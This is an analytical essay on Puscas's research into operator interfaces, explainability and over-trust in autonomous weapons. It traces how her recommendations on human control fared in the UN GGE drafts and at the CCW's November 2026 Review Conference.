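Explainable AI tries to make the behaviour of AI systems understandable. Puscas distinguishes explainability, which concerns why a system produced a result and usually comes afterwards, from display transparency, which shows what the system is doing in real time. She considers transparency arguably more valuable during military operations. Explanations can still help when there is time to study them, because they help the operator understand the system better for the next engagement.

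A popular technique called LIME makes small changes to an input and records how the output changes. For example, a program might blur different parts of a photograph that the software has labelled "rocket launcher". If the label disappears when the program blurs the launch tubes, the software was using a sensible feature. If it disappears when the program blurs the trees, the software has probably learned to associate launchers with woodland.

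An explanation from a tool such as LIME would be valuable to an engineer testing the weapon, but less useful to an operator with seconds to decide. Puscas notes that LIME is sometimes unreliable, and that few people other than machine-learning experts can understand the available explanation tools.

### An 87% probability

Some designers have proposed showing the operator a probability, such as an 87% chance that an object is a legitimate target. Puscas asks whether 87% is enough to engage, what the remaining 13% means, and whether the screen should instead read "13% uncertainty". Johnson told her that such a display was little more than an "AI that mimics a relationship with the human via numbers".

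The number has a clear meaning if the system is calibrated, so that its stated probabilities match how often it is right. In that case, about 13 of every 100 identifications it marks as 87% probable are wrong. Puscas does not make this calculation, and it answers only part of her question.

An average can hide large differences in accuracy between settings. Of those 100 identifications, 80 might come from open desert, where the system is right 95% of the time, and 20 from towns, where it is right 55% of the time. It would then make 76 correct identifications in the desert and 11 in the towns, or 87 in total. The system is calibrated overall, but an operator who sees "87%" over a town has only a 55% chance of hitting the right object.

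The right decision also depends on how bad each kind of mistake would be. If a commander considers a mistaken strike nine times as bad as letting a real launcher escape, firing makes sense only when the target is more than 90% likely to be a launcher. At exactly 90%, the expected harms of firing and not firing are equal (0.1 × 9 = 0.9 × 1). If a mistaken strike is only four times as bad, the threshold falls to 80%. A reading of 87% would justify firing in the second case but not in the first.

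Whether an attack is lawful depends on more than this calculation. IHL requires attackers to take precautions, so an operator who has time to look again may have to do so, whatever the calculation shows. Lawfulness also depends on who is nearby. Software can estimate whether an object is a launcher, but a person still has to judge whether attacking it would be legal.

None of this justifies hiding uncertainty from operators. Puscas also cites studies in which information about a system's uncertainty improved performance, including when people had to take over from the machine. An operator could use low confidence figures to decide which identifications to check first.

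In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), about 200 participants were more confident in their own decisions when the AI's certainty was high. The difference was only about 0.2 to 0.4 points on a seven-point scale, and adding an explanation did not change their confidence. This response is reasonable if the AI is well calibrated, but it could make a bad decision feel safer when a brittle system is used in unfamiliar conditions.

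### Persuasion, workload and blame

Puscas warns that explanations can persuade people to accept a result they should check. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) gives this warning some support. Participants made a decision, saw the AI's prediction and then saw an explanation. Their average confidence rose from 3.61 to 3.81 after the explanation, but they were no more accurate than with the prediction alone.

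Explanations can also raise users' trust in an AI above their trust in their own work. In *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (2025), users who scored medical recordings gave an average trust rating of 8.8 to an AI with explanations, 7.3 to a version without them, and 8.4 to their own manual scoring. The higher trust is a problem only if the AI's accuracy does not justify it.

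Other studies found that explanations had little effect on behaviour. In *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (2026), people making parole decisions agreed with the AI 58.9% of the time without explanations of its fairness and 56.6% with them. The difference was not statistically significant, but a study with 48 participants could easily miss a modest effect. In *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026), participants liked the explanations and looked at them, but the explanations did not significantly change how much of the AI's advice they accepted. The researchers compare this to "placebic" explanations, which increase trust just by being present, whatever their content.

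There is also evidence that the right explanation can help. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) reanalyzes an experiment on detecting deceptive text, in which all three types of explanation reliably improved people's decisions. The participants had done poorly on their own, so they had a lot to gain from extra information. This suggests that designers should first find out what operators cannot see for themselves. A warning that mud covers half the camera lens might be more useful than a detailed explanation of why the software chose a label.

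Deciding on parole or scheduling nurses is very different from defending against missiles, and Puscas adds that explanations can increase an operator's workload in intense combat. A crew with 30 seconds to deal with six incoming objects has five seconds for each, and reading even a good explanation could take most of that.

El-Assady also said in her interview that if a weapon's AI were fully transparent, people might blame an error entirely on the operator, who supposedly had the information needed to prevent it. Puscas considers this a disproportionate burden, since no mechanism exists for holding an AI accountable. This moral and legal concern can arise without explainable AI, as it did in 2003, when an Army board recommended reprimanding the Patriot officer. A good record of what the screen displayed could also protect an operator, for instance by proving that a warning appeared only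 two seconds before impact.

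## Her advice to governments and what became of it

Puscas wrote her 2022 report for diplomats in the GGE, which had adopted eleven Guiding Principles by consensus in 2019. The United States helped to draft them, according to *Human Responsibility Retained*, from the Lieber Institute at West Point, the US military academy. Two of the principles bear directly on her work.

Under principle (c), human–machine interaction can take different forms at different stages of a weapon's life, and it should ensure that any use of the weapon complies with international law. The quality and extent of this interaction depend on the operational context and on the weapon as a whole. Under principle (i), states making policy on these weapons should not anthropomorphise the technology by describing it as if it were a person.

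Principle (c) sets an aim but no minimum level of human involvement. One government could require an operator to approve every shot from a gun that defends an airfield against rockets, while another could rely on settings chosen hours earlier, and both could cite the operational context. According to the Chair's summary of the 2020 session, which Puscas reprints, many commentaries gave principle (c) primary importance, but several called for more work on how much human involvement it requires.

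### Three recommendations

Puscas asked the GGE to take up that work in three ways:

1. Discuss human–machine interaction in detail, including the connections between interface design, training, explainability and trust.
2. State more clearly what human control should achieve, so that the people who develop interfaces have something to aim for. The meaning should be relevant to different weapons and operational contexts.
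3. Examine, with technical experts, what human–AI teaming means for human control.

She does not propose a ban, a minimum time for decisions or a list of what a screen must show, and in her report she takes no position on whether states need a treaty. This restraint suits an adviser to a group in which one delegation can hold up a text. It also makes her advice hard to test, because a government could support all three recommendations without changing any of its weapons.

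The second recommendation is the most demanding. The Chair warned in the 2020 summary that there might be no "one size fits all" set of requirements. An operator defending against rockets has seconds to act, while one looking for a parked launcher may have an hour, so a rule strict enough for the second case could be unworkable in the first. Boulanin and colleagues' standard of reasonable certainty about a weapon's effects avoids this problem, but an engineer designing a console also needs to know details such as whether it must show what the weapon will do if the radio link fails. Puscas identifies this gap between diplomacy and engineering but leaves the GGE to fill it.

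### The dispute over "teaming"

Engineers use "teaming" to mean work in which a person and a machine depend on each other. For example, software in an air-defence post might rank incoming objects by threat while the operator tells it that the enemy is jamming one of the radars. The ranking is unreliable without that information, and the operator cannot follow 50 objects without the software. Puscas cites researchers who expect people and machines to train together as "peers", each with their own expertise and authority to act.

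Applying the word "authority" to machines is awkward in an army, where people who hold authority also answer for what they do. After a strike that killed civilians, an officer might say that a machine "teammate" had picked the target, as if the two shared the blame. Puscas says that engineers use "authority" as a metaphor and do not mean to give machines legal responsibility. But she suggests that the GGE consider whether principle (i) needs elaboration in light of the technical vocabulary, and how to keep that vocabulary from confusing questions of accountability.

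The dispute does not divide engineers neatly from governments. The UK Ministry of Defence's doctrine centre proposed the term "human–machine teaming" in 2018, and an expert paper submitted to the GGE repeated it in 2020. Puscas also cites Boulanin and colleagues, who think the military's insistence on the term shows that it wants to keep humans in control. Even if so, an army can still organise a team so that the human only approves what the machine proposes.

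Some engineers write of a system that "trusts" its operator. Puscas says that this arguably refers only to a mechanism that verifies the operator's inputs, and so leaves human responsibility intact. A better term would not settle the matter, because the mechanism could still override an operator's order to cease fire.

Principle (i) is a warning against treating machines too much like people. Elke Schwarz, a political theorist whose doubts about the word "control" Puscas reports, objects that the GGE treats them too much like tools. Unlike a hammer, targeting software can influence its user's choice of what to hit. For example, if it searches 3,000 images and shows an officer only the ten most likely to contain a rocket launcher, she can reject all ten but cannot consider the other 2,990.

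Puscas mentions this objection in a footnote and says her discussion of anthropomorphic language raises a similar question. That discussion mostly concerns legal responsibility, so it only partly answers Schwarz. The GGE has good reason to hold the officer responsible, because nobody can punish a machine, but holding the officer responsible does not give her more choice. Puscas's own evidence about excessive trust and poor displays supports Schwarz on this point, and her third recommendation would at least have the GGE discuss it.

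### New York and confidence-building measures

In December 2024, the UN General Assembly called for informal consultations on autonomous weapons, open to all member states. According to UNODA, they were meant to cover issues the GGE might not have discussed in detail. Acheson (2025) reports in *It's Time to Write the Rules on AWS* that at least 96 states took part in New York on 12 and 13 May 2025. On the second day, Puscas briefed the session on security considerations, according to the list of speakers in Reaching Critical Will's *Statements to the 2025 Informal Consultations on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems*.

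Acheson, who supports a ban, criticised UNIDIR for suggesting that larger and more "inclusive" datasets could solve the problem of biased algorithms. Acheson objected that this would give armies and police even more of people's data without their consent. Acheson does not say which UNIDIR speaker made the suggestion, and Puscas's colleague Shimona Mohan also briefed delegates, in the session on technology, so there is no basis for attributing it to Puscas.

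Puscas has also worked on confidence-building measures, which are steps states take to avoid misreading each other's intentions. Her 2023 classification of AI risks was groundwork for such measures, and she returned to them in a 2024 paper. They might help in her scenario of a surveillance drone that strays over a tense border. If the two countries had a direct line for reporting malfunctions, the drone's owner could explain the error before the neighbour responded to an apparent attack. The neighbour would still have to believe the explanation, and an attacker could use the same line to lie.

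Measures like these do not require a treaty. As a modest example, the GGE's draft of December 2025 encourages states to exchange their practices for the legal review of new weapons. The exchange is voluntary and takes national security and commercial secrets into account.

### Human control in the rolling text

The GGE discussed human control at length after 2022, as Puscas had recommended, though it had only 30 days of formal meetings between 2024 and 2026 for the whole subject of autonomous weapons. Reaching Critical Will's *Documents from the 2025 CCW Group of Governmental Experts* lists a background paper by the Chair on "context-appropriate human judgement and control", the central phrase in the draft. Delegates were still debating the phrase's meaning in September 2025, according to Reaching Critical Will's *Group of Governmental Experts on autonomous weapons digs into details of elements*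 (2025). A month later, Liu's *International Regulation of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2025) still listed how to ensure human control among the main disagreements.

The rolling text of 18 December 2025 covers most of the subjects in Puscas's report:

| Subject | Puscas, 2022 | GGE on LAWS, December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Interfaces | Design them for the user's task, and don't mistake "understandable" for "simple" | States should provide "understandable" interfaces |
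| Training | Teach the system's limits and likely failures, and update training as the system changes | States should train personnel in the capabilities and limitations of the autonomous functions |
| Intervention | Operators need to monitor the system and be able to deactivate or override it | States should ensure timely deactivation "and/or" a self-destruct or similar mechanism |
| Systems that learn | Help operators follow how the system changes | The system should not significantly modify its mission parameters without human intervention |
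| Excessive trust | Give operators meaningful tasks and calibrate their trust | States should prevent and mitigate automation bias as much as possible |
| Human–AI teaming | Discuss what it means for human control | No provision |

Because of the words "and/or", a drone that ignored all commands after launch but destroyed itself after 40 minutes would satisfy that clause. The timer limits how long the drone can do harm, but an operator who sees an ambulance arrive in the fifth minute cannot stop the attack. The clause therefore does not guarantee the chance to intervene that Puscas considers important when circumstances change. Other clauses still apply, including a prohibition on using LAWS if their effects "cannot be anticipated and limited" as IHL requires. According to the Chair's 2020 summary, a deactivation requirement might go beyond what states require of weapons already in service,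 which may explain the clause's looser wording.

On systems that learn, the draft is stricter than anything Puscas recommends. Under one clause, if a crew sets a drone to attack only rocket launchers, the software should not add fuel trucks to the list, even if the two often travel together. However, the software might keep the same list and still change how it recognizes a launcher. A separate clause calls for a review of modifications that significantly affect how a weapon identifies targets. Neither clause calls for retraining operators after such a change, although the broader training provisions could cover it.

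The draft also gives interface designers little guidance beyond the word "understandable". It is more specific about the weapon and its environment, mentioning limits on types of target, duration, area and the number of engagements. Puscas's second recommendation had therefore been only partly addressed by the end of 2025.

### What the September report removed

The GGE issued another version of the rolling text in June 2026 and put the final elements into the report it adopted on 4 September. During the negotiations, Mexico welcomed the addition of predictability, explainability and traceability to the draft. According to a United Nations transcript, its delegate called them crucial to meaningful human control and accountability. Human Rights Watch says that the final report omits all three, along with reliability and the design and development of weapons, and that Russia and the United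 States were among the states that weakened the text.

The loss of "design and development" affects Puscas's subject most directly, because a commander cannot redesign a console during an attack. The large screens on the Vincennes, for example, lacked real-time altitude because of choices engineers had made long before. However, according to the United Nations transcript, the Chair told a preparatory meeting that the report still contains measures for various stages of a weapon's life cycle, and that these rest on a requirement that people can understand the weapon's use and anticipated effects.

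The central phrase also changed, to "control and human judgment". In the new order, "human" clearly describes the judgment but not necessarily the control. Greece preferred the earlier wording but accepted the new one because the text clarifies that humans exercise the control, according to a United Nations transcript. Türkiye read the phrase more narrowly, saying that it creates no legal standard beyond existing IHL and does not require constant direct control, according to another United Nations transcript. Puscas would accept that control need not be constant and direct, since she also says that it does not depend only on taking over manually. But if the phrase creates no new legal standard, her question about what human control requires is left to existing law, which states interpret differently.

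### Did Puscas influence the text?

Much of the resemblance between her report and the GGE's drafts comes from earlier GGE documents. The GGE's 2019 report already listed "readily understandable human-machine interfaces and controls" and the training of personnel as ways to reduce risk. The Chair's 2020 summary mentioned predictability, operators' understanding of the system and the ability to deactivate it. Puscas reprinted these passages in an annex, so in these areas she was following the GGE.

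Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it, is more likely to reflect her influence. It appears in the December 2025 draft but not in the passages she reprinted from 2019 and 2020. She had presented delegates with her findings on excessive trust, so some of them knew her work. But she usually writes of "over-trust" and "complacency", many other researchers have studied the problem, and the draft cites no research. A working paper in which a delegation credited her would be much stronger evidence.

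The December draft does not discuss human–AI teaming, which was her most distinctive request. It addresses the legal worry behind principle (i) by saying that nobody can transfer responsibility to a machine, but it does not address Schwarz's worry about how machines shape people's decisions.

### The Review Conference of November 2026

The GGE's September report went to the CCW's Seventh Review Conference in Geneva, where states had to decide what to do next. By then, according to Human Rights Watch, 76 states supported moving to negotiations on binding rules, including 70 of the treaty's 128 parties. Halfway through the conference, the campaign Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states in favour of a binding instrument, in *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. A state can support an instrument in principle without supporting negotiations now, so the difference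 between the two figures does not necessarily mean that 22 governments changed their minds.

Austria had argued for binding rules at the preparatory meeting. It said states need legal clarity, because a "myriad of national approaches" could undermine international law, and that another round of discussion would not settle what the GGE had left open. The ICRC wanted a binding instrument to go further than the GGE's elements. In a working paper, it recommended prohibiting autonomous weapons that target people directly.

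Russia, which opposed new restrictions, told the same meeting that IHL already applies in full and that LAWS could reduce harm in war. Türkiye said that the GGE's work should not be a step towards a binding instrument. China and the United Kingdom took less definite positions and asked for a new mandate that could win consensus or broad support.

Russia's claim about reducing harm may be true of some weapons. A system that identifies vehicles more accurately than a frightened soldier could save lives. This supports allowing accurate weapons, but it does not count against a rule barring weapons whose effects their users cannot anticipate. The argument from existing law is stronger, because IHL already forbids indiscriminate attacks. Its weakness is that Russia also wants each state to choose its own forms and methods of control, which would create the differences that worry Austria. A treaty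 that merely repeated "control and human judgment" would not remove those differences, since states could still read the phrase as Türkiye does. Binding rules would need more precise content.

According to Løvold's newsletter, which is critical of the outcome, a clear majority initially backed a proposal to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028. Its supporters then made repeated concessions to win over Russia and the United States. At about two in the morning on 21 November, the text still proposed to "negotiate" an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both phrases, and they were gone by half past three. States agreed instead to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument".

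The New Indian Express' *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026) presented the outcome as a step towards an agreement, while CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) called it watered down. Schwarz called it a "damp squib outcome that threatens human control and human life". She evidently still thinks human control is worth defending, despite her doubts about how the GGE uses the idea.

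The experts will continue drafting until 2028 and will recommend whether the instrument should be legally binding, according to the Japanese news report *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (日本時事新聞, 2026). Because the CCW works by consensus, Russia or the United States could still block a binding protocol. Governments that want one could negotiate a treaty outside the CCW, as Løvold urges, but it would bind only the states that joined it.
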